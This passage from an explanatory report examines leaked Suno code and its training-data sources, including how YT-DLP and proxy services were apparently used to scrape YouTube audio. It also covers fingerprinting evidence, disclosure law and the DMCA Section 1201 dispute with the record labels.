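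This limits what anyone can conclude from the shares. YouTube supplied about 70% of the listed hours, but its share of all Suno's training data could be lower or higher. If Suno had 20 million recordings, the 4.7 million in the two YouTube sets would be less than a quarter of them. If the unlisted recordings also came from YouTube, its share would be higher than 70%. The absence of Spotify or SoundCloud from the list is also not evidence that Suno took nothing from those services.

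Suno gives a newer figure of "over 100 million music audio files" for its training data in its California notice for music models (the version online in early December 2026). But the notice lists users' own content and licensed material among the main sources, so it describes a very different collection from the one in the leaked code. You can't work out how much Suno had scraped by subtracting one number from the other.

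The exact number of audio files used in training would help readers interpret the leaked figures, but Suno wants to keep it from its competitors. On 29 May 2026, seven weeks before the leak, Suno asked the court to seal the number (Suno, 2026). Georg Kucsko, now Suno's chief technology officer, said that nobody had disclosed it outside the lawsuit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno moves to keep size of its AI training data sealed*.

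Universal and Sony already knew the figure from discovery. Their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Impoundment* (2026) objected that Suno's redactions also covered a second, smaller number, the count of recordings the labels had identified as theirs. Suno was willing to let the labels refer publicly to "millions" of recordings, but not to give the precise total.

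Suno's argument about competitors has some merit, since the amount of data is an important choice in building a model. But a competitor could probably learn more from the leaked list than from a single total, because the list breaks the collection down by source. The list's age is the main limit on its value to a competitor.

The most important omission for musicians is a list of tracks. 404 Media published the names and sizes of the datasets, and roo noted that the hack had produced no public tool for looking up a song. Someone with an album on YouTube Music can't tell from these figures whether Suno copied it. Universal and Sony can examine the training data under an inspection agreement in their lawsuit, and Suno said in May that it was not trying to seal the identity of any recording they found.

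## How Suno collected audio from YouTube and other sites

Suno downloaded audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free program that saves media from YouTube and other sites. According to Judge Saylor's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026), Suno told the labels in discovery in May 2025 that it had used tools such as YT-DLP and its predecessor, YT-DL. In its public answer of September 2026, Suno admitted using YT-DLP but did not mention YT-DL, although the labels had named both (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*). Udio has also admitted getting some of its training data with YT-DLP, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio admits to scraping YouTube audio for AI training*.

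The leak added details that Suno's answer left out, including a plan to download podcasts and the company through which Suno apparently sent its requests.

### How YouTube delivers a video

According to UMG Recordings, every YouTube video has two web addresses. One is the page address that people copy and share, which leads to a web page with a video player. The other, which the page doesn't display, is for a separate media file containing the sound and pictures. The player has to request that file from YouTube's servers before the video can play.

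For some videos, including the labels' music videos, YouTube adds a step that the labels call the rolling cipher. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group then representing the developers of YT-DL, explains how it works in *Takedown of the youtube-dl Repository* (2020).

1. When someone opens the page, YouTube sends the browser a small program in JavaScript, the standard programming language of web pages.
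2. The browser runs this program, which calculates a value called a signature.
3. The browser puts the signature into the address of the media file and sends the request to YouTube.
4. YouTube's servers start sending the file.

YouTube changes the calculation from time to time, so software that has simply memorised the old method stops working.

The labels say that YouTube's "cipher" encrypts part of the file's address, and EFF says that the video itself is not encrypted. A file copied from YouTube will play in any ordinary media player. Netflix and other subscription services encrypt the video as well and give the keys only to approved players, so a copied file is useless without a key.

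YouTube lets paying subscribers download videos, but the copies are temporary and play only in YouTube's app, so a developer can't easily train a model on them.

### Two descriptions of YT-DLP

YT-DLP uses a page's address to find the address of the media file, then downloads the file. It can also keep just the audio and convert it to a common format such as MP3. Because the process is automatic, downloading two million recordings takes a developer little more effort than downloading two hundred.

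The labels described YT-DLP in a filing against Udio, whose legal name is Uncharted Labs. In UMG Recordings' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc.'s Motion* (2025), they wrote that the program deciphers the rolling cipher and extracts the hidden address, and they compared this to picking a lock. Ordinary viewers must use YouTube's player, with its advertisements and its age and country limits, whereas a YT-DLP user gets a file without these restrictions.

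EFF says that YT-DL, like a browser, reads the JavaScript that YouTube sends to every visitor, works out the signature and sends it back. The program contains no password or secret key. EFF compared the cipher to a door with a foreign-language inscription telling travellers to say "friend" and enter, so anyone who can read the inscription can open the door.

The RIAA persuaded GitHub to remove YT-DL in 2020, and GitHub restored the program after EFF wrote the letter. Yout, a stream-ripping service, made a similar argument when it sued the RIAA. It alleged that a person could download a YouTube video using only the Chrome browser, according to the US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc* (2022). If so, YouTube hides the file's address only by not showing it on the page.

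The two sides agree on most of the mechanics but disagree about whether a program defeats the cipher if it follows YouTube's instructions without YouTube's permission. TorrentFreak's *RIAA Counters Yout.com Stream-Ripper Brief at U.S. Court of Appeal* (2023) reports that, in Yout's appeal, the RIAA quoted Yout's own account of reading JavaScript to get a signature and argued that this described a protection measure. Unlike a browser, YT-DLP keeps a permanent copy after getting the signature. EFF replies that the signature step does nothing to prevent copying, because it works the same way whether or not the program saves the file.

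The versions of YT-DLP available in 2023 and 2024 read YouTube's script more crudely than a browser would, but they still had to produce a signature that YouTube would accept. Instead of a browser's full JavaScript engine, they had a basic interpreter that relied on a large set of text-matching patterns, according to OSnews. In late 2025, YT-DLP's developers announced that YouTube had changed its challenges so drastically that the program would soon need a full engine too.

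Saylor did not choose between the two accounts, writing in August 2026 that it was "not clear" whether the tools use a key that YouTube issues, bypass the cipher altogether or do something in between. He was deciding only whether the labels could add a claim, so he had no technical evidence to weigh.

In a motion in a separate lawsuit by the musician Anthony Justice, Suno (2025) also argued that anyone can already watch YouTube freely and that the cipher only restricts copying. This argument doesn't depend on how YT-DLP works. Whether the downloading was illegal depends partly on the distinction between access and copying, which comes from Section 1201, the part of US copyright law on circumventing access controls.

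### Bright Data and the proxies

YT-DLP can find the media file behind a page, but every request it sends to YouTube comes with an IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection being used. Websites often limit how many requests they accept from one address, which is a problem for someone who wants millions of files. If a visitor goes over the limit, the site may block the address or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

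Suno would have stood out very quickly. At one clip every ten seconds, day and night, a single connection would need 233 days to fetch the 2,013,545 clips that Suno recorded for YouTube Music. Spread over 1,000 addresses for a month, the same job comes to about 67 clips a day from each address. That is less than four hours of music, so each address could pass for a keen listener. (These numbers are only an illustration. It is not known how many addresses Suno used.)

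A proxy makes this possible by passing on a request under its own address. Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells access to proxies along with other scraping tools and data services. On its website, the company advertised a service that "bypasses anti-scraping mechanisms and solves CAPTCHAs", according to Jonathan Corbet, a Linux journalist who was complaining about AI scrapers. The company also claimed to have more than 100 million residential IP addresses, which belong to home internet connections. These are especially useful to scrapers because a website that blocks them risks shutting out real customers.

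404 Media reported that the leaked code "suggested" Suno was using Bright Data's proxies to scrape songs from YouTube. The cautious wording is probably right, because code can show that a programmer set up a connection to a proxy service but may not show how much audio came through it. It also can't show whether Bright Data knew what its customer was downloading.

For downloads on this scale, the most likely reason to use proxies is to avoid YouTube's limits, although they have other uses, such as checking how a website looks from another country. Using proxies is separate from the dispute about the cipher, because a proxy hides where a request comes from but does not help work out a file's address. Ordinary viewers do not spread their requests over rented addresses, even if EFF is right that programs like YT-DLP behave like a browser.

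Scrapers may also disguise themselves with fake user-agent strings. A user-agent string is the text with which a program identifies itself to a website, so a fake one can make a scraper look like an ordinary browser. Reddit alleges that SerpApi, a company that scrapes search results, combined fake user-agent strings with proxies, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

Gerencia 360 Music (2026), a label that has sued both Suno and Bright Data, alleges that Suno also took music from Spotify, SoundCloud and Tidal, partly with Bright Data's help. The code that 404 Media described does not support this. It links the proxies only to YouTube, and none of those three services is among the datasets.

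Bright Data said it was reviewing the lawsuit and that it provides "access to publicly available information on the open internet", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Bright Data sued again by 'Blurred Lines' lawyer Richard Busch*. It called such access "legally recognized and well established". The company did not say in its statement whether Suno had been a customer.

A judge dismissed a suit against Bright Data by the social network X in May 2024, according to Bright Data's law firm, Proskauer (2024). Meta dropped its remaining claim against the company after losing a ruling on the scraping of public data from its sites, as Bright Data's chief executive announced in an open letter. But X and Meta were trying to control material on their own platforms. The judge in the X case held that copyright law overrode X's claims about copying, so that ruling is little help to Bright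 Data against plaintiffs who own copyrights.

### Choosing and labelling the music

Suno's programmers planned to filter out any scraped audio that wasn't music, but it is not known how the filter worked. It could have relied on the websites' categories or used software to detect speech and noise. The filter would probably have removed much of the audio from Freesound and much less from YouTube Music.

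Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI*, an account of a German copyright case, reports that it was largely undisputed that Suno linked audio files to their titles, genres and lyrics. Suno then converted these "bundles" into tokens for training. The case concerned versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model, both released in 2024, so the description fits the period of the leaked code. The description also supports the obvious reading of the name "ytm_tagged".

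A Suno spokesperson said the company does not use artist names as a category of training metadata, Music Business Worldwide reported. The statement was in the present tense, so it may not describe what Suno did in 2023. Even without the artist's name, a title and full lyrics are enough to identify most songs.

Other code searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to isolate vocals. A model can learn vocals much more easily from these recordings because it doesn't have to work out which parts of the sound belong to the singer. Suno had good reason to want them, since Shulman had described vocals as a weak point.

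A search like this would return both choirs singing without instruments and vocal tracks from pop songs with the backing removed, since "a cappella" can mean either. Fans post many of these vocal tracks without the label's permission. Removing the instruments does not remove the label's copyright in the singer's recorded performance. 404 Media reported the searches but not how many recordings they produced.

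### The podcast plan

Podcasts are technically much easier to collect than YouTube videos. Most podcasts have an RSS feed, a public file that lists the episodes and the addresses of their audio files. Podcast apps use these feeds to find and download new episodes, and a scraper can do the same without having to get past a rolling cipher like YouTube's. The episodes are normally still under copyright.

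According to 404 Media, Suno used PodcastIndex, an online directory of podcasts, to identify 420,000 shows with at least five half-hour episodes, and "sought to download" roughly 1 million hours of audio. That is more than two and a half times the total for the nine datasets in the leaked list.

The million hours may have been a target that a programmer worked out in advance. Five half-hour episodes from each of 420,000 shows come to 1.05 million hours, almost exactly the reported figure. Downloading every episode would almost certainly have produced a much larger total, because many podcasts run for years. Suno probably planned to take about five episodes from each show, which would give the model a wide variety of voices and prevent a few hosts from making up most of the collection.

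It is less clear how much of this audio Suno downloaded. The hacker told 404 Media that Suno had scraped podcasts through their feeds, so it may have obtained at least some. But the leaked list of datasets has no entry for podcasts, and the reported code shows only that Suno selected shows and tried to download them. Storage would not have been much of an obstacle, since a million hours of audio at a typical MP3 quality of 128 kilobits per second takes up about 58 terabytes, which fits on three large hard disks.

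Suno is unlikely to have collected podcasts for this dataset, since it was filtering non-music out of it. It may have wanted them for a speech model like Bark. Even if Suno downloaded everything it planned to, this would add only about 2.1 million recordings, too few to bring the leaked list up to the "tens of millions" that Suno told the court about.

### Deezer, Genius and Pond5

404 Media could not tell from the files how Suno had taken audio from the platforms other than YouTube, and Suno's admission about YT-DLP covers only YouTube. In its motion against Justice, Suno objected that he had alleged no facts about protection measures on any other platform, or about how Suno got past them. The leak has since revealed the names of several of those platforms.

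Jamendo alleges that Suno trained on a dataset of about 55,600 tracks that Jamendo had licensed only for non-commercial academic use, according to Music Business Worldwide. The leaked list gives 3,726 hours for Jamendo. If this is the same collection, the tracks average four minutes each, a normal length for a song, so Suno may have downloaded a ready-made research dataset instead of scraping Jamendo's website.

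There is no equally simple explanation for the other three. For Deezer, Suno would have needed one method for previews and another for full songs. If the audio listed under Genius came from YouTube, YT-DLP would also explain how Suno got it.

Pond5 is the most puzzling source because Suno had so much audio from it. Suno could have bought licences, but they would have been expensive for such a large part of the library. It could have used free previews instead, but if they carried a spoken watermark, a model trained on thousands of hours of them might reproduce it in songs. To avoid that, Suno would have had to remove the watermarks, find previews without them or get clean copies some other way.

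## How the leak compares with other evidence of Suno's training data

Record labels, music publishers and journalists had spent two years trying to find out what Suno trained on before 404 Media published its article. By July 2026 the labels knew far more about individual songs than the leaked comments show. The leak added a public list of sources, with an amount for each.

| Evidence | Where it came from | What it supports | What it leaves open |
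|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tests, June 2024 | Songs the labels generated with Suno | Suno probably trained on certain famous songs | Which recordings it copied, and from where |
| Suno's statement to the labels, May 2025 | Suno itself, during discovery | Suno downloaded audio from YouTube | Which recordings, and how many |
| ICMP's datasets, September 2025 | A music publishers' trade body | Suno scraped YouTube, according to the labels | How the datasets are connected to Suno |
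| Fingerprint matches, January 2026 | Suno's training files | Suno had copies of specific recordings | Which website each copy came from |
| The Atlantic's databases, June 2026 | Four datasets for training music AI | Specific tracks are in those datasets | Whether Suno used them |
| The leak, July 2026 | Comments in Suno's source code | Suno collected audio from several sources, in given amounts | Which recordings |

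### What the labels found by prompting

In 2024 the labels could examine only Suno's output, and some of their prompts clearly identified the song they hoped to get. For "Rock Around the Clock" they entered "1954 rock and roll bill haley comets" along with the original lyrics. For "Great Balls of Fire" they named Jerry Lee Lewis and Sun Studio. UMG Recordings alleged that all ten results had a large leap up in pitch to the word "great", as the original does.

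The labels wrote that their test "sometimes" reveals a recording in the training data. They did not say how often it failed, though ten resemblances in twenty attempts would be much better evidence than ten in ten thousand. Suno tried to learn more by asking for the usernames and email addresses of the labels' investigators, apparently to show that soundalikes are hard to produce, which might help its fair use defence. Levenson, the magistrate judge handling discovery, refused the request in *Order Regarding Discovery Disputes* (2026) because the rules protect work that a party does to prepare for a lawsuit, but added that nothing in those rules stopped Suno from looking for the investigators in its own user logs.

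A failed prompt doesn't show that a song was absent from the training data, since a model can train on a song without ever reproducing a recognisable part of it. Prompting was also slow, and gave the labels a list of 560 recordings out of the millions they own.

### Suno's statement and the publishers' datasets

In discovery, each side can send the other interrogatories, written questions that the recipient must answer under oath. Suno's May 2025 statement about YT-DL and YT-DLP was apparently an interrogatory answer, since the labels' complaint cites one as its source for the same fact. The labels' experts had started inspecting Suno's source code on 26 February 2025 and its training data on 15 April, according to UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026). The labels were therefore in a good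 position to check what Suno told them.

This statement is better proof than the leak that Suno used YouTube, because it came from Suno and nobody has to establish that a hacker's files are genuine. 404 Media wrote that the hacked data confirmed the labels' accusation about YouTube, but the labels had already known for fourteen months that it was true. As the judge later described it, the statement covered only YouTube and gave no amounts.

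The International Confederation of Music Publishers (ICMP) made its own accusation in September 2025, when it gave Billboard private datasets that, according to UMG Recordings, show that Suno scraped recordings from YouTube. The labels did not explain in their complaint how ICMP got the datasets or what ties them to Suno, so the complaint alone is a poor basis for judging them. Suno has since admitted the scraping but has not identified particular videos, so the datasets could still be useful if they do.

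### How fingerprinting identifies a recording

The labels identified individual songs with audio fingerprinting, which compares a compact summary of a recording's sound with a library of known recordings. They used Audible Magic, a commercial service to which record companies regularly send their music. Fingerprinting systems differ in detail, but they generally work like this:

1. Software cuts a recording into short overlapping slices and measures how strong the sound is at each frequency in each slice.
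2. It keeps only the most distinctive features, such as the loudest peaks and the time between them. The result is the fingerprint, which is far smaller than the audio.
3. The system searches its library for a recording with the same features in the same order and with the same spacing. A few shared features could be chance, but a long run of them hardly ever is.

Saving a song as an MP3 changes the file completely but leaves most of the peaks in place, so the fingerprint still matches. A cover version normally doesn't match, because no two performances have exactly the same timing and sound. Fingerprinting therefore avoids Suno's objection about "Johnny B. Goode". A model could have learned the tune from any of hundreds of versions, but a match to Chuck Berry's recording means that Suno had that recording.

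The total of 113,879 hours in the leaked list can't be used to identify the songs in it, because almost any two million pop songs would have a similar total length. Suno (2026) made a similar argument about the total file count it wanted to seal, saying that the figure "does not reveal any particular works".

The labels needed most of 2025 to get permission for the analysis. By their account, Suno agreed in June to let their experts make fingerprints, withdrew its consent in July, and objected on security grounds to sending the fingerprints to Audible Magic. Levenson was sceptical of the security concerns, and the two sides reached an agreement in October. The experts then spent two weeks in a secure room making fingerprints from petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data. They began matching the fingerprints on 25 November 2025, also the date that Have I Been Pwned gives for the breach, and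 finished on 2 January 2026. The labels' filing misprints the year of the November date as 2026.

The experts matched Suno's files to "millions" of recordings that companies affiliated with Universal or Sony had supplied to Audible Magic. Each match listed the recording's artist, title, supplying company, and ISRC (a standard code that identifies it).

The often-quoted figure of 61,026 is much smaller because it counts only the recordings the labels chose to add to their lawsuit. Before adding a recording, they had to check that they owned it and had registered it with the US Copyright Office. Sony compared the codes with its registration certificates by hand. If "millions" means at least two million, the 61,026 are no more than about 3% of what the experts found. (The judge later refused to add them to the case.)

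Fingerprinting also has limits. A track that samples an old record may match that record, and one performance may appear in the library several times under different codes, so the number of matches could exceed the number of distinct recordings. But Suno would find it awkward to attack the technology in general, because in October 2024 it announced that it would use Audible Magic to check the audio its users upload.

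A match also doesn't show where Suno got the file, but the leaked list gives some evidence. UMG Recordings alleged that "many (if not all)" of the copyrighted recordings in the training data came from YouTube. "All" looks doubtful, because about 30% of the hours on the list are in datasets named after other sources, and a subscription service like Deezer carries plenty of Universal and Sony music. This could matter in court because the claim about YouTube's rolling cipher can only cover recordings that Suno took from YouTube.

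### The Atlantic's searchable databases

In June 2026 The Atlantic published databases in which musicians can look up their own work. The staff writer Alex Reisner had found four datasets for training music AI, with about 21.2 million tracks in total, according to Hypebeast's *Bad Bunny, Taylor Swift Among 21 Million Artists...*. The largest has 12 million songs and another has 9 million, so the other two are small. (The headline turns 21 million tracks into 21 million artists.)

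The searchable datasets are the most practical evidence for a musician without a lawyer, because searching for a song takes only a minute. But finding the song proves only that it is in one of the datasets. Someone who wants to sue Suno also has to show that Suno used that dataset, and Hypebeast's account doesn't link the two.

In the main case against Suno, Universal and Sony had received matches from Suno's own files five months before the music site AI Musicpreneur called searchable proof of which songs trained a model "the hard evidence these cases have lacked". The site's claim is therefore wrong about that case, though it may be true for independent musicians. Suno's spokeswoman, Rachel Racusen, responded to the investigation by saying that reproductions of training data "should not happen", which concerns what Suno generates, not what it trained on.

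### Checking the Jamendo figure

Jamendo alleges that Suno trained on an academic dataset of roughly 55,600 Jamendo tracks, and the leaked list has 3,726 hours under Jamendo's name.

Jamendo filed its claim on 29 June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide, sixteen days before 404 Media's article. Jamendo can't have picked the number to fit the published leak, so the claim and the leak are separate pieces of evidence that agree.

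The agreement is encouraging but fairly loose. Suno could have scraped a similar number of tracks from Jamendo's website, though it would have had to stop early because the full catalogue is much larger. The dataset's exact running time would be a far better test than its track count. If it were at or very near the leaked 3,726 hours, a coincidence would be unlikely. A difference of a few per cent would be less conclusive, because Suno may have discarded some tracks or failed to download them. A difference of a thousand hours would suggest that Suno got its Jamendo audio some other way.

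### Testing what Suno has said about its data

Suno told 404 Media in July 2026 that it had trained on "publicly available music files" from third-party websites on the open internet. The leak mostly supports this if "publicly available" means that anyone could listen. That doesn't establish whether Suno was allowed to copy the music. The academic Jamendo dataset, for example, was publicly available, but its licence, according to Jamendo, allowed only non-commercial use. "Publicly available" also differs from "public domain", which describes works without copyright protection. Almost every current hit is publicly available but still under copyright.

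In 2024, Suno also told the court that it collected its data "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". Music Business Worldwide pointed out that Deezer and Pond5 require payment for access. But Suno's statement could still be accurate if the company took only free previews.

It is also unclear what "and the like" covers. If the labels are right that YT-DLP breaks an encryption measure, Suno respected paywalls and passwords but got past a third kind of barrier that it did not mention. Suno doesn't accept that the cipher controls access, so it can say without contradicting itself that it respected every access control it met.

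Suno's description of the code as outdated and "no longer in use" is plausible, since 404 Media also dated it to 2023 and 2024. But a company can keep using data for years after it stops using the code that collected it, and Suno's statement doesn't mention whether the scraped recordings were still in its training data in 2026. The labels have asked for documents on how Suno used sound recordings to develop its later models, versions 4.5 and 5. Levenson considered the topic relevant but left the two sides to agree on how to produce the information.

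### The California disclosure

Suno's spokesperson also pointed to the company's disclosure under AB 2013, a California law that required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online by 1 January 2026, including the sources or owners of the datasets. The law requires only a "high-level" summary and doesn't define the term, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). It also has no compliance mechanism, so a vague notice carries little risk.

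The notice for Suno's music models, as it stood in early December 2026, is vague. It lists users' content and activity, "certain other licensed content", descriptions written by language models, and some instrument samples, but names no website and doesn't mention collecting music from the open internet. The separate notice for Suno's speech models does mention audio from third-party websites, in almost the same words the spokesperson used about music. Suno may have rewritten the music notice since July, because it was then preparing new models with the music industry.

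The notice is incomplete even as a description of the newer models. Suno says it started collecting data for its music models in 2023. It had only a trial version for most of that year, and its deal with Warner was two years away, so users' songs and licensed music can hardly account for what it was collecting. The leaked code is much better evidence of what Suno collected in that period.

Suno also writes in the notice that the volume of its data is "consistent with the number of outputs" that people have generated with its service. This suggests that many of the 100 million files are songs that users made with Suno. At the mid-2026 rate, users would generate 100 million songs in about two weeks. If older models trained on scraped recordings, and newer ones train on the older models' output, the scraped music still indirectly influences what Suno generates.

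### Why outsiders gained more than the labels

By the time of the leak, Universal and Sony had been inspecting Suno's code for almost seventeen months and had identified millions of their own recordings, but they could publish very little of what they had learned. Under the inspection agreement, all training data is for attorneys' eyes only. The labels' experts examined it in a secure room, on computers without internet access, and with few exceptions could not take copies away.

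The judge had also granted Suno's earlier request to seal details of the information it "used (or did not use)" to build its dataset. In May 2026, after a member of the press objected, he ordered Suno to justify sealing the total number of files, and Suno later asked again to keep the number secret, according to *Suno seeks impoundment of total number of audio files used to train model* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright cases.

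Audible Magic's library holds recordings from many companies besides Universal and Sony, so the experts probably found matches for those as well. But the labels had agreed that the experts would anonymise these matches before handing over the results, so an independent label couldn't learn from Universal or Sony whether its own music was in the files.

The leak was a much bigger change for companies outside the lawsuit, such as Pond5 and Deezer, which could see their names in the list. Independent musicians learned less, but they now knew which websites to worry about.

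The leak helped the labels somewhat, because their lawyers can discuss 404 Media's public report more easily than a sealed document. The lawyers would presumably have to avoid confirming or correcting the report's figures based on what they had seen in the secure room.

Suno's internal documents are probably more useful to the labels' case than the code. Levenson allowed the labels to pursue documents in which Suno contrasted gathering data "legally" with methods such as "scraping like via You Tube". If Suno's staff drew that distinction, it would help the labels argue that the infringement was wilful, which allows much higher statutory damages. The code comments that record hours of audio are not evidence of whether the programmers thought they were breaking the law.

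### Whether a court can use the hacked files

American courts have no general rule against using stolen material in a civil case. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, and in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors keep papers that private individuals had stolen. A judge can still punish a party that stole evidence or arranged the theft, and may exclude the material. There is no sign that anyone suing Suno was involved in the breach.

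A plaintiff who wanted to use the files at trial would face more ordinary obstacles:

- The plaintiff would need enough evidence for a jury to find that the files are genuine. Suno has made this easier by acknowledging that the incident mainly involved its source code.
- Courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof that it is true. The programmers' comments would probably get in, because the rule doesn't cover what a company's employees say about their work while they have the job.
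- 404 Media's article would have more trouble, since it is a reporter's account of what the programmers wrote. The plaintiff would need the files or a witness who knows what is in them.

These rules matter much less at the start of a lawsuit. A complaint needs only plausible allegations, and plaintiffs often take them from news reports. If the case survives, the plaintiff can ask Suno for the original code in discovery instead of relying on the hacker's copy. The leak is therefore most useful to people who had not yet sued and had little else to put in a complaint.

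The law also protects journalists fairly well. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because he had no part in the recording. A rival AI company that obtained the code would be in a weaker position, because trade secret law can make a business liable for using secrets it knows were stolen.

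## Whether downloading from YouTube broke the law on access controls

Suno has admitted in court that it took training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, so Universal and Sony don't need the hacked files to prove it. They still have to show that the downloading was illegal. In a filing of 20 October, Suno denied that it was, according to PayAuthors' summary, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026).

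The labels allege that Suno infringed copyright whenever it copied one of their recordings, and Suno's main defense to that claim is fair use. They also allege that Suno violated Section 1201 by getting past YouTube's rolling cipher, regardless of what it did with the audio afterwards. The Section 1201 claim could therefore survive even if a court decides that training on the recordings was fair use.

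### What Section 1201 forbids

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), when copyright owners feared uncontrolled digital copying. The law protects the technical locks that owners put on their works and treats two kinds of lock differently. An access control makes people use an approved method to reach a work, as the encryption on a film DVD does. A copy control lets people reach the work but restricts copying or other infringing uses.

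| | Getting past the lock | Distributing tools made for getting past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Copy control | Not forbidden by Section 1201 | Forbidden |

Congress left out a ban on getting past copy controls because ordinary copyright law already covers copying, and some copying is fair use. Someone who defeats a copy control to make an unlawful copy can still lose an infringement suit, but hasn't broken Section 1201.

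Suno used YT-DLP but did not distribute it, so this claim depends on whether YouTube's rolling cipher controls access or only copying. If it controls only copying, Suno wins on this claim, no matter how many of the labels' songs it downloaded.

The statute defines its main terms except for the most important one, "access". A measure "effectively controls access" if it ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Circumventing it means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing or disabling the measure, without that authority. A weak measure can still meet the definition. Courts protected DVD encryption long after programmers had cracked it, so Suno can't win just by showing that the cipher is easy to beat.

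### The labels' argument

The argument in UMG Recordings' amended complaint of 25 August 2026 has four steps:

1. Universal and Sony own the recordings and uploaded them to YouTube.
2. YouTube encrypts the address of the media file. Reaching the file requires a process, which YouTube's player carries out whenever someone plays the video.
3. The labels and YouTube allow people to stream the recordings this way. They do not allow anyone to take permanent, unrestricted copies.
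4. Suno used YT-DLP to reach the files without the player and without permission, which was circumvention.

Most of the dispute is about the second and fourth steps. The labels make the second harder for themselves by describing the cipher as a way of preventing "any downloading, copying, or distribution of the videos", which is roughly how one would describe a copy control. In the parallel case against Udio, they answer that one measure can control both access and copying. DVD encryption, for example, forces viewers to use a licensed player and also stops them from copying the film.

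The labels also cite *UMG Recordings v. Kurbanov*, a Virginia case that record companies won against the operator of two stream-ripping websites. It is a weak precedent for this dispute because Kurbanov lost by default, so the court didn't have to test the labels' account of the cipher against opposing arguments.

The complaint also mentions YouTube's terms of service, which are useful mainly as evidence that Suno had no permission. Breaking a website's terms may be a breach of contract, but Section 1201 concerns technical measures, and a written rule against downloading isn't one.

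### Suno's reply

Suno argues that anyone can watch a YouTube video for free, so the cipher doesn't control access to it. In its opposition to the new claim, Suno accused the labels of conflating "accessing" songs with "copying" them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025). Suno called YouTube "the paradigmatic online platform" whose content people can reach without circumventing anything.

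Suno relies mainly on *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark's printers ran an electronic check that the toner cartridge was made by Lexmark, and the company argued that this check controlled access to the copyrighted software inside the printer. The appeals court disagreed because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory. The judges compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock, which does not control access to the house. Suno argues that access to YouTube's content is similarly open because anyone can press play.

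The answer depends on what "access" means. If it means being able to hear the song, YouTube gives it to everyone. But if it means obtaining the file that contains the song, viewers get it only through a player that works out the file's hidden address. According to Van der Sar (2025), in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, the RIAA takes the second view in its litigation with Yout, a stream-ripping service it accuses of confusing a right to watch with a right to download.

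The technology supports arguments on both sides. A browser has to receive the sound before it can play it, so an ordinary viewer's computer already holds the data, at least briefly. YT-DLP mainly lets the user keep the file, which looks much more like copying than access. But courts have held that people who rip a DVD with unlicensed software circumvent an access control, even though a licensed player also reads the whole film and the viewer may watch it as often as they like.

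Suno's argument also has some force as a matter of policy. Most measures against copying work by limiting how people can get at the data. If all of these count as access controls, Congress's decision not to ban the circumvention of copy controls would have very little effect. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy made a broader version of this complaint in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"* (2026), a guest post on a law professor's blog. Writing after a court accepted a rolling-cipher claim in January 2026, he warned that the DMCA was displacing copyright law for public content.

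### Whether the labels can sue over YouTube's cipher

Suno has also pleaded that the labels lack standing, meaning the right to bring this claim. Under Article III of the Constitution, a plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused. The DMCA separately allows only people "injured by a violation" to sue over circumvention. PayAuthors reports that Suno objected on both grounds in its October answer to the labels' second lawsuit.

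The likely argument is that YouTube built and runs the cipher, so any injury from bypassing it is YouTube's, and that the labels' injury came from the copying, for which they already have an infringement claim. The labels say in their complaint that the circumvention harmed them by enabling infringement on a huge scale.

The labels probably have the stronger argument that they can sue. Section 1201 defines both access controls and circumvention in terms of the copyright owner's authority, so it would be odd if owners could not sue. A ruling in a dispute over Google search results also suggests that some judges take a broad view of who can sue. Reddit sued SerpApi, which scrapes those results, and the AI search company Perplexity for getting past Google's protections to reach Reddit posts. The protections belonged to Google, and *dmca 1201*, a series by Masnick and Dark Helmet on the blog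 Techdirt, points out that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts. A judge nevertheless let most of Reddit's Section 1201 claims proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb.

However, Suno's objection would become stronger if it won on fair use. The labels say the circumvention hurt them because it led to infringement, but a fair use ruling would mean there was no infringement. They would then need to point to some other loss, such as advertising revenue or the licence fees that Suno avoided paying. Saylor, the judge in the labels' case, has not yet ruled on standing.

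### Hellerstein's ruling against Udio

The labels made the same accusation against Udio in New York. Udio asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein to dismiss the circumvention claim, arguing that the cipher was a copy control. He refused on 15 April, four months before Saylor's ruling, in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Hellerstein, 2026).

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and considers only whether they could plausibly amount to a violation. Hellerstein thought the facts alleged against Udio could. Udio had argued that YouTube's protections work differently from DVD encryption, but he found too little in the complaint about how they work to decide whether the difference mattered. He therefore left open how to classify the cipher and invited Udio to raise the argument again once the two sides had gathered evidence.

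In May he reached the same result in a case brought by independent musicians, writing that he saw "no reason to deviate" from his earlier reasoning. That case also covered Spotify's access controls, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026).

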